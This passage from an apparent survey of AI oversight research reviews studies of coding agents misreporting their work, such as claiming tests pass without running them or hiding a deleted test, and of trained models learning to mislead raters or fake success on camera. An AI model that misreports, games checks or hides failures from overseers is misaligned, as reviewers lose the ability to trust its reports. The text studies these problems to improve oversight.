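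Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the lengths of the plan, log and report explained little of the correlation, but controlling for length doesn't remove this built-in link. They could estimate its strength by pairing each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session, because that report can't be skewed toward the plan. The result for the most divergent sessions is still suggestive, because the formulas don't require repair to be positive in those sessions. But the measure compares only types of action, so an agent that planned to edit one file and edited another would appear to have followed its plan.

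### How often reports are false

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, but this measure failed validation. In a sample of 99 claims, the model marked 66 as supported and a human coder marked only 36. The coder rejected claims such as "All tests pass" in a session where the agent had searched the test files but never run them. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts, so their study doesn't establish how often reports are false.

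Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions, including sessions from SWE-chat, for problems that developers objected to or corrected. The search found 16,118 such problems. In 22.6% of them, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. Only breaking an explicit instruction and misunderstanding the request were more common.

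Problems of all kinds became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. Some of that growth may come from a shift toward command-line agents, because misreporting occurred in 27% of problems with those agents, compared with 20% for agents built into code editors. Within each type of agent, the increase in misreporting's share wasn't statistically significant.

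These figures leave out every false report that a developer believed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* by sampling reports whether or not anyone had complained. They checked 435 reports from SWE-chat by hand and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or didn't support. Their published accuracy figures imply that about a fifth of individual claims (484 of 2,356) were unfaithful in this sense. The developers in SWE-chat had volunteered to make their sessions public, so the rate could differ elsewhere.

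A separate set contained 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after developers challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Many of these claims accompanied real work. One agent submitted a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the successful health check was for the previous version, and the new one hadn't started.

### Omissions that change the verdict

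Many of an agent's actions don't matter to the reader. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) went through 96 web tasks step by step and found that only 25% of the steps were needed to trace or verify the agent's answer. The rest included loading home pages, retrying and following dead ends.

An omission matters when the missing fact would have led the reader to reject the work or look more closely. In the invoice example, nobody needs to know that the agent opened the date file twice, but most developers would want to know about the deleted test. The omission score doesn't distinguish between the two. If the agent had reported the deletion and left out that it read the invoice code, the score would still be 0.7.

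Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested for an important omission in agents' reports. They planted defects in sets of files, had 12 models review the files, for example to find security problems in a billing service, and asked the models to report how much they had covered. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs.

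| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 409 | 58% |

A reader who sees only the reports can't distinguish the first row from the last two. Those three rows cover 988 reports that disclosed no gap, and the agent had opened every file in only 37% of them. The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete.

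These rates come from deliberately demanding tasks, so they probably overstate the problem in everyday work. The last column also combines tasks of different difficulty, so skipping files may not explain all the differences between rows.

Admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build and improve other agents, found nine final reports that contradicted the records. All nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the records. The sample is small, but it makes sense to check claims of completion first.

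It is harder to tell how much inaccurate descriptions affect people's decisions. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) studied 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reviews before they go into a project. Projects accepted 28% of the changes where the agent's description matched the code poorly, compared with 80% of the others.

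GitHub Copilot wrote most of the poorly matched descriptions, and projects accepted only 3% of the changes it submitted with them. For the other four agents, acceptance rates calculated from the published figures are 62% for changes with poorly matched descriptions and 82% for the rest. Some of the rejected changes may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty changes and work-in-progress labels. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026), reviewers responded faster to better-structured descriptions, but good structure didn't guarantee acceptance.

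Replacing human readers with automated judges doesn't solve the problem. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's stated reasoning can sway the judges' verdicts even when the agent's actions are unchanged.

### Linking claims to evidence

One proposal is to link every claim in a report to the record that supports it. In *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), an agent that answers questions about images links each sentence it writes to the tool result behind it. It also states whether the sentence quotes the result, condenses it or draws an inference from it. Automated checks test whether the result exists, whether it contains the cited evidence and whether that evidence supports the sentence. During training, an answer earns no reward if any link fails these checks.

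The links also seem to improve the answers. A model trained on examples of tool use got 70.9% of the questions right. That rose to 73.6% when the examples included links, and to 78.2% after further training that rewarded valid links.

In *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026), a system outside the agent uses the session's records to draw a graph in which a reviewer can trace a claim back to the files, commands and tests behind it. In one demonstration, an agent added a function to a software library, tested it, then fixed an overlooked case and tested again. The graph showed which test run covered which behavior, which the agent's final status message did not. A language model decides which records support which claim and can get this wrong, so the system keeps the original records visible. Kim and colleagues demonstrated the system on two sessions but didn't test whether it helps people find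 errors.

Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL, a system that picks out the web pages an agent relied on, reopens them with the same searches and filters, and highlights the evidence. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, using HANSEL for four and an ordinary list of source links for the other four. They could see the agent's full list of steps in both cases. When they reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the source links.

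People corrected 19 of 28 wrong answers with HANSEL and 17 of 28 with the source links, a difference that could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more clearly, from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. As with the checklist that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, people became more confident without clearly catching more errors. HANSEL still has the benefit of saving time.

Software may be better at this kind of checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's records. Based on their figures, it caught 421 of the 484 unfaithful claims and raised 42 false alarms. The language model behind the detector, when simply asked to find unfaithful claims, caught 289 and raised 78. However, the researchers scored both against their own labels, which they acknowledge may share some of the detector's errors.

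Links make it easier to check what an agent wrote, but not to notice what it left out. The invoice report could pass a claim-by-claim check because each of its three claims corresponds to a real action. To find the deleted test, someone has to start from the log and look for important actions the report doesn't mention.

Software could do some of this automatically. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 1,148 actions looked like irreversible commands, such as deleting whole folders. That is about one for every five sessions, so a tool could list them all without making the reports much longer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also suggest flagging any outcome the agent claimed but never verified, such as passing tests when no tests ran.

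Agents could also write better reports. Yang and colleagues recommend that reports state what the agent checked, under what conditions, and what it hasn't checked. The invoice agent could have written, "Corrected the date and deleted one failing test. I haven't run the tests since." That is about as short as the original report, and the developer would know to run the tests before accepting the change.

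## How clips, numbers and questions shape preference labels

A developer who believes a coding agent's false report may accept one bad change, but a mistaken judgment used as training data can affect everything the agent does afterwards. Many of the judgments used in training are preference labels, and the people who supply them usually see much less of an agent's behavior than someone reading a trace does.

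In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) describe a typical labeling session. Their 16 participants helped train agents that control simulated machines, such as a cart that has to swing a pole upright and balance it. For each choice, they watched two clips, each about two seconds long, and could replay them as often as they liked. Then they pressed a key to pick the better clip or call the two equal. A session lasted 1 to 1.5 hours, and each agent learned from only 40 or 48 choices.

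The researchers also advised participants in writing that a clip in which the pole swung higher was better, even if neither clip was good, and that a pole spinning in full circles was usually worse than one that barely moved. Newcomers probably need this help, because a two-second clip of a half-trained agent can be hard to interpret, but it means the labels partly reflect the researchers' idea of progress.

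Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning and found that fewer than half had tested their method on people other than the authors. Researchers often replace human raters with a program that chooses between clips according to a known reward. This is convenient, but it can't show whether people would choose the same way.

### Two models of a choice

An algorithm that learns from people's choices needs a theory of how they make them. The usual one, which Christiano and colleagues used, is that the clip with the higher total reward tends to win. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the total for clip A is $R_A = \sum_t r_t$, and their formula can be rewritten as

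$$P_{\text{sum}}(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behavior. This shortfall is the clip's regret:

$$\text{regret}(A) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the total future reward the agent can expect in situation $s_t$ if it behaves as well as possible from then on. $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the Q-value of the action in the clip, $a_t$, again assuming the best possible behavior afterwards. A perfect action has no regret. Raters should prefer the clip with less regret, so

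$$P_{\text{regret}}(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))}}$$

Suppose the corridor robot is ten steps from the right door, it loses 1 point with every step, and the trip ends when it arrives. In clip A it takes three steps toward the door, and in clip B it takes three steps away. Both clips total −3, so the sum model predicts that raters will split 50–50.

Clip A has a regret of 0 because the robot couldn't have done better. In clip B, each step has a regret of 2, one point for the step itself and one for the extra step needed to undo it. The clip's regret is therefore 6, and the regret model predicts that raters will choose clip A 99.8% of the time.

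The exact figure depends on the size of the rewards. If each step lost the agent 0.1 points, the regrets would differ by only 0.6 and the prediction would fall to 65%. The sum model would still predict an even split.

The models also make different predictions when luck affects the outcome. In the earlier example, the robot that drove straight at the woman and happened to miss her earned 8 points, and the robot that swerved earned 7.7, so the sum model gives the swerve a 43% chance of being preferred. If the robot's estimates are right and swerving was its best option, going straight had a regret of 2.5, and the regret model gives the swerve a 92% chance.

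Knox and colleagues illustrate a third difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. In the other, the car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it leaves out the crash, while the second includes the scrape. They suspect that most readers will prefer the second clip, as the regret model predicts.

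They also collected labels from people in a simple delivery game. Regret predicted these choices better than the sum did, and the rewards learned with the regret model led to better behavior.

Part of the reason is that choices based on regret contain more information. If raters in the corridor example followed the sum rule, they would choose at random between any two three-step clips that ended before the door, so no number of these choices would reveal where the door was. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels, choices based on regret always contain enough information to recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one, while choices based on sums sometimes don't.

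However, the regret model assumes that raters can tell good decisions from bad ones. This assumption is reasonable when they watch a robot walk away from a door, but less so when they watch a two-second clip of an unfamiliar machine.

### Changing how raters choose

Knox and colleagues changed the model to fit people, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, tried to change people's choices to fit the model. In their delivery game, a vehicle loses one point per move and gains one point per coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Raters learned these rules and practiced driving before they labeled any clips. The researchers therefore knew what raters were supposed to value and could check whether the learned reward matched it.

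In the first experiment, one group saw each clip's total reward, another saw its regret, and a third saw neither. Nobody told the raters to use the numbers. In the second experiment, the researchers taught raters to calculate one of the two quantities and base their choices on it. They repeated this training with new raters, who then labeled clips from a different game.

The last experiment changed only the question. The comparison group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Another group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which should favor the sum. A third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which should favor regret.

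| Change | Raters per group | Choices closer to the sum rule | Choices closer to the regret rule | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers displayed | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < .01) | Yes (p < .01) | Better with both rules |
| Training | 10 | Yes (p < .01) | Yes (p < .01) | Worse with the sum, better with regret |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Yes (p < .01) | No | Better with both rules |
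| New question | 9 | Yes (p < .05) | Slightly, not significant | Better with both rules |

To test a learned reward, the researchers worked out the best policy for it and scored that policy under the game's real rules. They compared how often each set of labels led to nearly perfect play, but didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant.

The p-values also make the evidence look stronger than it is. They come from comparing individual labels, and in the training experiment ten people supplied up to 500 labels per group. One person's 50 choices are likely to resemble each other, so a few unusual raters could strongly affect the results.

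The sum-trained raters learned to follow the rule that the algorithm assumed, yet the algorithm learned a worse reward from their labels. Training people to fit a model is therefore useful only if the model is a good one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse reward to a weakness that Knox and colleagues had identified, which is that choices based on sums can leave the reward undetermined.

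Training toward regret didn't carry over to the new game, possibly because it was tiring. Raters in that group found it harder to focus and to follow the rule than those who had learned to add up rewards. There was also less room for improvement, since untrained raters' preferences already fit the regret model fairly well.

Rewording the question takes much less effort than training, but its effects are hard to predict. In another experiment with ten raters per group, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping raters would consider both the reward in the clip and where the vehicle ended up. The new wording significantly shifted choices toward regret, which the researchers hadn't intended. The question about decision-making, which they had written to favor regret, had no significant effect.

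### Correction or steering

One argument for coaching raters, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did, is that no question is neutral. "Which path do you prefer?" leaves raters to decide whether to judge the result or the decision. If half judge the result and half judge the decision, many of the labels will be interpreted incorrectly by an algorithm built on a single rule.

On this view, collecting labels is like designing a survey, and a developer who leaves the interface alone still influences the answers without knowing how. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their labels when they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm.

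But the experiments can't show that the changes leave people's values unaffected, because the researchers supplied the values. They taught everyone the same points system and excluded people who seemed not to understand the task. Ordinary raters have no such system. If asked which corridor trip had "better immediate outcomes", they might consider only whether the parcel arrived and ignore how close the robot came to the woman. The labels would then not reflect her alarm, even if the raters cared about it.

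The developer's choice of rule also matters. In the experiment with the new game, untrained raters fit the regret model better than sum-trained raters fit the sum model. Teaching people to add up rewards therefore moves them away from how they already judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge a reason to do it anyway, which is that some models make the algorithm simpler or let it learn from fewer labels. Training people toward regret is easier to defend because it mostly makes them more consistent.

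A fairer test would be to train one agent on labels from coached raters and another on labels from uncoached raters, then ask people who had never heard of either rule which agent they would rather have in their building. If they chose the agent trained on the coached raters' labels, the coaching probably helped raters express what people want.

Developers may not have to choose a single rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of labels for different rules, so that an agent can learn more than it would from one set alone. In their lottery example, the agent could learn from labels based on results that winning is better than losing, and from labels based on decisions that buying a ticket is a mistake.

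### How long a clip should be

A rater can't judge what the clip leaves out. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) had eight people rate clips of simulated robots, one clip at a time. One robot had a single leg and was supposed to hop forward without falling. The pole-balancing sessions used 50-step clips, but the researchers found that length too short for judging the hopping robot, so they allowed up to 200 steps. Their instructions ranked several hops in a row above a single hop, and a very short clip may not have room for several.

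The researchers chose this length while designing the study, so their results don't show how much worse the ratings would have been with shorter clips. They avoided much longer clips because reward models tend to have more trouble learning from them. When one rating covers 200 steps, it is harder to determine which steps led to that rating.

A clip also ended early if the robot fell, so raters could partly judge a clip by its length. This did little harm here, because raters were supposed to penalize falling. But a rater who had learned to associate long clips with success would make mistakes in a task where a good agent finishes quickly.

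Longer clips can also make the two models of choice agree. If both corridor robots continue to the door, the first takes 10 steps in total and the second 16 (three away and 13 back). Their totals are −10 and −16, so the sum model now also predicts that raters will choose the first 99.8% of the time. Knox and colleagues show that the models always agree when both clips start in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance.

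A developer who can show whole trips therefore has less need to coach raters. But whole trips take longer to watch, and speeding up the footage could make a clumsy robot look more skilled.

Rating clips one at a time also lets people show that two clips are both bad. Someone comparing the two can only pick one or call them equal, and neither answer shows this. But people use rating scales differently. When Kharyal and colleagues let participants choose their own number of levels, the participants used anywhere from 4 to 12.

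### Displaying a score

Displaying a number was enough to change people's choices in the delivery game, but people don't always follow a score. In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), five volunteers compared clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window. The clips played side by side, with each clip's total reward above it. In some pairs, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower score. Cao and colleagues explain that behavior can score well and still look clumsy or indirect.

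The two results are compatible because raters in the delivery game had learned that points were the goal, so following the number made sense, whereas people watching a robot arm have their own idea of how to open a window.

The volunteers may still have relied on the scores when they were unsure. Cao and colleagues asked them to avoid ties and offered the score as a reference for ambiguous pairs. The experiment had no group without scores, so it can't show how many choices the display changed.

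Displaying a score also partly defeats the purpose of asking people. The score came from the task's own reward function, which the algorithm was supposed to do without. If the volunteers had always chosen the higher score, a computer could have produced the same labels. Labels add the most information where people disagree with the score. Showing 8.0 above the corridor robot's lucky pass and 7.7 above its swerve would encourage raters to prefer the pass, even though it was a near miss.

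### Length and formatting in written answers

Raters who help train chatbots compare written answers instead of clips. Most algorithms treat the whole answer as a single step, which mostly removes the difference between the sum and regret models. But an answer's appearance can still affect which one raters choose.

Much of the evidence comes from websites where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The sites rank the chatbots by these votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) examined why GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high on one such site, Chatbot Arena, and Claude surprisingly low. The ranking changed after the researchers adjusted for answer length and for markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold type. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the adjustment to emoji and emotional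 tone. Arena acknowledges that a positive tone may simply be more common in better answers.

A much newer paper, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analyzes about 137,000 Compar:IA votes on 116 models. Compar:IA is a similar site run by the French government. The paper estimates how strongly each feature was associated with winning, after accounting for the other features and for which model wrote the answer. The last column of the table converts these estimates into the chance of winning an otherwise even contest.

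| One standard deviation more of | Change in the odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary variety | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold type | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Emoji | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Lists | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |

These features often occur together, so the separate figures are uncertain. For example, when Zilinskas and colleagues left out length and vocabulary, the figure for bold rose to about 20%. One standard deviation of extra length raised the odds by 45% for answers shorter than the median, but by only 6% for longer ones. This would make sense if voters value completeness, since a very short answer is more likely to leave out something important.

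Bold type was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning a vote when people voted after one question, but only 3.1% higher odds when they voted after several. The figure for vocabulary variety hardly changed. Perhaps people pay less attention to formatting once they have read more of what a chatbot writes. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who do may have different questions or tastes.

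An advantage of two or three percentage points has little effect on a single vote, but it accumulates over many votes if a model uses bold type in nearly every answer. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the site's live ranking in July 2026, the operators' own adjustment for style moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first.

Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that adjusting rankings for formatting makes them better measures of ability. They compared the original and adjusted rankings with seven tests of skills such as science, mathematics and programming. The adjustment slightly weakened the agreement with all seven, although none of the differences was statistically clear. If formatting mainly misled voters, the adjustment should have strengthened the agreement. The comparison is limited because some of the models whose rankings changed most,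 including GPT-5.3, weren't in the main set of test results.

We can't tell from the votes whether formatting misleads people or helps them. Bold type in a recipe may make the steps easier to follow, and a model that knows which steps matter may be better at choosing what to emphasize. Adjusting for bold type would then remove part of what made the answer good. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that settling the question requires an experiment that varies the presentation and keeps the content the same. They recommend publishing both rankings until then.

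In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. A reader can see at a glance that an answer is short, but has to know or look up the facts to notice that it is wrong.

Training can turn a slight preference for longer or more heavily formatted answers into a strong tendency, because the algorithm keeps reinforcing whatever raises the score. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a chatbot trained with a reward model based on English-language preference labels began to use more markdown and to write answers substantially longer than was typical in the reward model's training data.

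## What agents learn when raters see only part of their behavior

In June 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind announced that they had trained simulated robots on people's choices between short clips. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes another robot that was supposed to grasp an object while raters watched on video. It learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the raters.

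A flat picture contains little information about depth, so a hand in front of a ball can look the same as a hand around one, even to a careful rater. Training reinforced the movements that raters chose, and they chose the ones that looked like grasping, so the robot could learn to fool them without intending to. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth.

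DeepMind (2017) reported a different failure in a companion post. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, an agent playing a ball game learned to hit the ball back and forth instead of trying to win points. More labels would probably have helped, because the reward model was extrapolating to situations that nobody had rated. They wouldn't have corrected the robot hand's behavior, since every new rater would have seen the same misleading view.

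### What raters believe happened

Lang and colleagues turned this kind of failure into a theory. An observation function, $O$, converts each trajectory $s$ into what the rater sees, $O(s)$. For the robot hand, it converts a real grasp and a fake one into nearly the same video. The rater then forms a belief, $B$, which gives a probability to each trajectory that could have produced the video. If $G$ is the true total reward of a trajectory, the rater will value what she sees at

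$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s)) \, G(s')$$

Suppose a grasp is worth 1 and a near miss 0, and the rater is 90% sure she is watching a grasp. She will value both trajectories at 0.9. A standard training algorithm assumes that raters see everything, so it treats 0.9 as the value of whatever the robot really did. Given enough choices, it will favor the agent with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, the one that looks best to the rater.

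A rater overestimates a trajectory if $G_{\text{obs}}$ is higher than $G$, and underestimates it if $G_{\text{obs}}$ is lower. With these terms, Lang and colleagues can define deceptive inflation and overjustification exactly, by comparing the trained agent with the agent that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** raters overestimate the trained agent more, on average, and it looks better to them.
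- **Overjustification:** raters underestimate the trained agent less, on average, but it performs worse.

They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning with the advisor. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the advisor learns more about it, but the two of them have no time to plan.

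Lang and colleagues prove that if training produces an agent that looks best but isn't best, and the best agent doesn't look best, at least one of these failures must occur. The argument is short. Let $J$ be an agent's average true reward, $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average reward as raters see it, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ the average overestimate and underestimate. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

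The trained agent has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best agent, so the left side is larger. The right side must be larger too, so $E^+$ has risen (deceptive inflation), $E^-$ has fallen (overjustification), or both.

The proof assumes unlimited labels and training that finds the agent that looks best to raters, and it doesn't show how large the failure is. It also doesn't apply if the agent that looks best is actually the best, which may be common in simple tasks such as a backflip, which is hard to fake on video.

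### Two agents with different failures

The invented agents below show how a partial view can reverse a ranking.

| Result of each run | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 60% | 50% |
| Fails visibly | 40% | 10% |
| Fails but looks successful | 0% | 40% |
| **Score from a rater who trusts appearances** | **60%** | **90%** |

Agent B fails in half its runs, but 80% of those failures look like successes, so a rater who trusts appearances would think it succeeds 90% of the time. That is 30 points above the rater's score for agent A, although B's true success rate is 10 points lower than A's. If training replaced A with B, that would be deceptive inflation, because the average overestimate would rise from zero to 40 points.

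A suspicious rater can cause the other failure. Suppose she gives only half credit for a success unless the agent documents it at length, so A scores 30%. A third agent documents everything at length, which leaves it less time for the work. It succeeds in 55% of runs, gets full credit for them, and replaces A. This is overjustification, because the rater no longer underestimates the agent, but fewer runs succeed than with A.

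Now suppose the rater knows that 80% of B's failures look like successes. If $a$ is the share of runs that look successful and $h$ is the share of failures that are hidden, the true success rate is

$$\frac{a - h}{1 - h} = \frac{0.9 - 0.8}{1 - 0.8} = 0.5$$

She now correctly ranks A above B, but the result depends heavily on $h$. If she thought that only 70% of B's failures were hidden, she would put its success rate at 67% and still choose B. She also needs a lot of runs. Even if she knows $h$ exactly, her estimate from 100 runs has a standard error of 15 percentage points, which is more than the difference between the agents.

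She still can't tell which runs failed. Of every 90 runs that look successful, 40 are failures, so the most accurate score she can give each one is 50/90, or about 0.56. She gives visible failures zero. Agent B can therefore still raise its average score from 0.50 to 0.56 by hiding the rest of its failures, without succeeding more often, unless she notices the change and lowers her scores. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true performance match if the rater knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly, but they consider this unrealistic.

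The training algorithm has a further problem, even if it knows what the rater believes. It has to work out how much she values a success, $x$, and a hidden failure, $y$, from the fact that she scores a successful-looking run at 0.56:

$$\tfrac{5}{9}x + \tfrac{4}{9}y = 0.56$$

The sensible values are $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, but $x = 0.2$ and $y = 1$ also fit the labels. An agent trained on the second pair would try to fail without anyone noticing, and more labels from the same view can't rule that pair out. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what the labels can't determine.

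The developer can remove the ambiguity here by specifying in the algorithm that a hidden failure is as bad as a visible one. The rater's scores for visible failures then show that $y$ is zero. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) generalizes this idea. It assumes that people judge a few features of behavior, such as whether the robot grasped the ball, instead of imagining every possible trajectory. If a rater approves and the developer knows she believed the ball was in the hand, the developer can infer that she likes grasping, and the algorithm can then reward real grasps.

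Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if raters' beliefs about what they see cover enough combinations of features. Finding out what raters believe is the hard part. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to represent those beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

Lang and colleagues ran a small test with simulated raters and agents that installed software. Standard training found the best behavior in none of the four cases, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors because the labels did not determine the true value of doing so. The theory predicted the same problem in one of the three successful cases, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

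### Giving raters a fuller view

A simpler solution is to give raters more visual information. The white lines made the robot hand's real grasps look different from its fake ones. A second camera at right angles to the first might also have worked.

When fully reviewing every run is impractical, Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few full reviews with many partial ones. In the example above, a rater who fully reviews just ten of agent B's successful-looking runs has a 99.7% chance of finding at least one hidden failure. For estimating the agent's success rate, one full review is as informative as nine partial ones, even if the rater already knows how often the agent hides failures.

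These figures assume that a full review always reveals the truth, but in experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who had an agent's whole trace still missed many errors. Lang and Forré give the example of a mathematical proof, which a rater can read in full without being able to tell whether it is correct. A rater's view can also be partial because she lacks the skill or time to use what she is shown.

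### Wrong answers that became harder to catch

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether training makes errors harder for people to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models, far weaker than today's, to answer questions about long passages and write short programs. They then compared how well people, limited mainly by time, judged each model's work before and after training.

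Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers about passages. Each had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, using the passage and the model's argument for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and most people would need around 15 minutes to read one. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code on their own tests. People earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

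The researchers used three training signals. They trained one reward model on the judgments of people who had evaluated arguments about the same kind of question with no time limit, and another on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because the students mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Training signal | Wrong answers accepted: before | Wrong answers accepted: after | All judgments that were wrong: before | All judgments that were wrong: after |
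|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

*The figures for wrong answers accepted cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.*

People approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but the models were hardly more accurate. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. Giving raters unlimited time probably doesn't solve the problem by itself, since the people whose judgments trained that row's reward model had no deadline.

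The result doesn't seem to come from a few gullible people or a lack of effort. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, depending on the signal. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its evidence more convincing, even when it had made up the evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the students' tests.

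Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people much less when they were wrong. Because the training method was otherwise similar, this suggests that the imperfect signal was the cause. The experiment covers only two kinds of task, and people with more time or expertise might have caught more errors.

The researchers then tried to detect the errors with a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. Probes had been almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but on this model they did little better than guessing. More encouragingly, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they game their scores, and that probes can detect it. The two findings are compatible because a model that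 takes a forbidden shortcut may represent it as a shortcut, while a model that argues for a wrong answer may have no internal sign that the answer is wrong.

### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

People often rate advice before they know how it turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when raters wait until they know more about the outcome. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see all the features of the products. During training, a language model played the shoppers. With one method, the shopper rated the conversation as soon as it ended. With the other, the shopper rated it after making a decision and learning whether the product met their requirements.

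When ratings came immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the quality of the shoppers' decisions fell, as the appearance view predicts. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, when neither did. With delayed ratings, satisfaction and quality rose together, and the chatbot said that no available model had 8K resolution.

Two hundred people then shopped with one chatbot or the other. The researchers scored each decision from −1, for a product that didn't meet the person's requirement, up to 1, for the cheapest product that did. Buying nothing scored zero.

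| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Quality of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (choosing to return the product) | 64% | 23% |

Before people learned the outcome, they were about equally happy with both chatbots. A developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second, even though people who used the first would have been better off, on average, buying nothing.

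The outcomes were simulated in training, so developers don't need to let people make bad purchases. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can even use the chatbot's own model of the world, as long as nothing the chatbot tells the shopper affects the simulated outcome, because the chatbot then has no incentive to distort that outcome. A television's resolution is easy to check, but the researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences take a long time or depend on many later decisions.

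An outcome check can also miss faults it doesn't test for. Wen and colleagues used two program tests as outcome checks in training, and this training made faulty programs harder to catch. They measured true correctness with an average of 34 tests per problem.

### Penalizing what an agent writes about its reasoning

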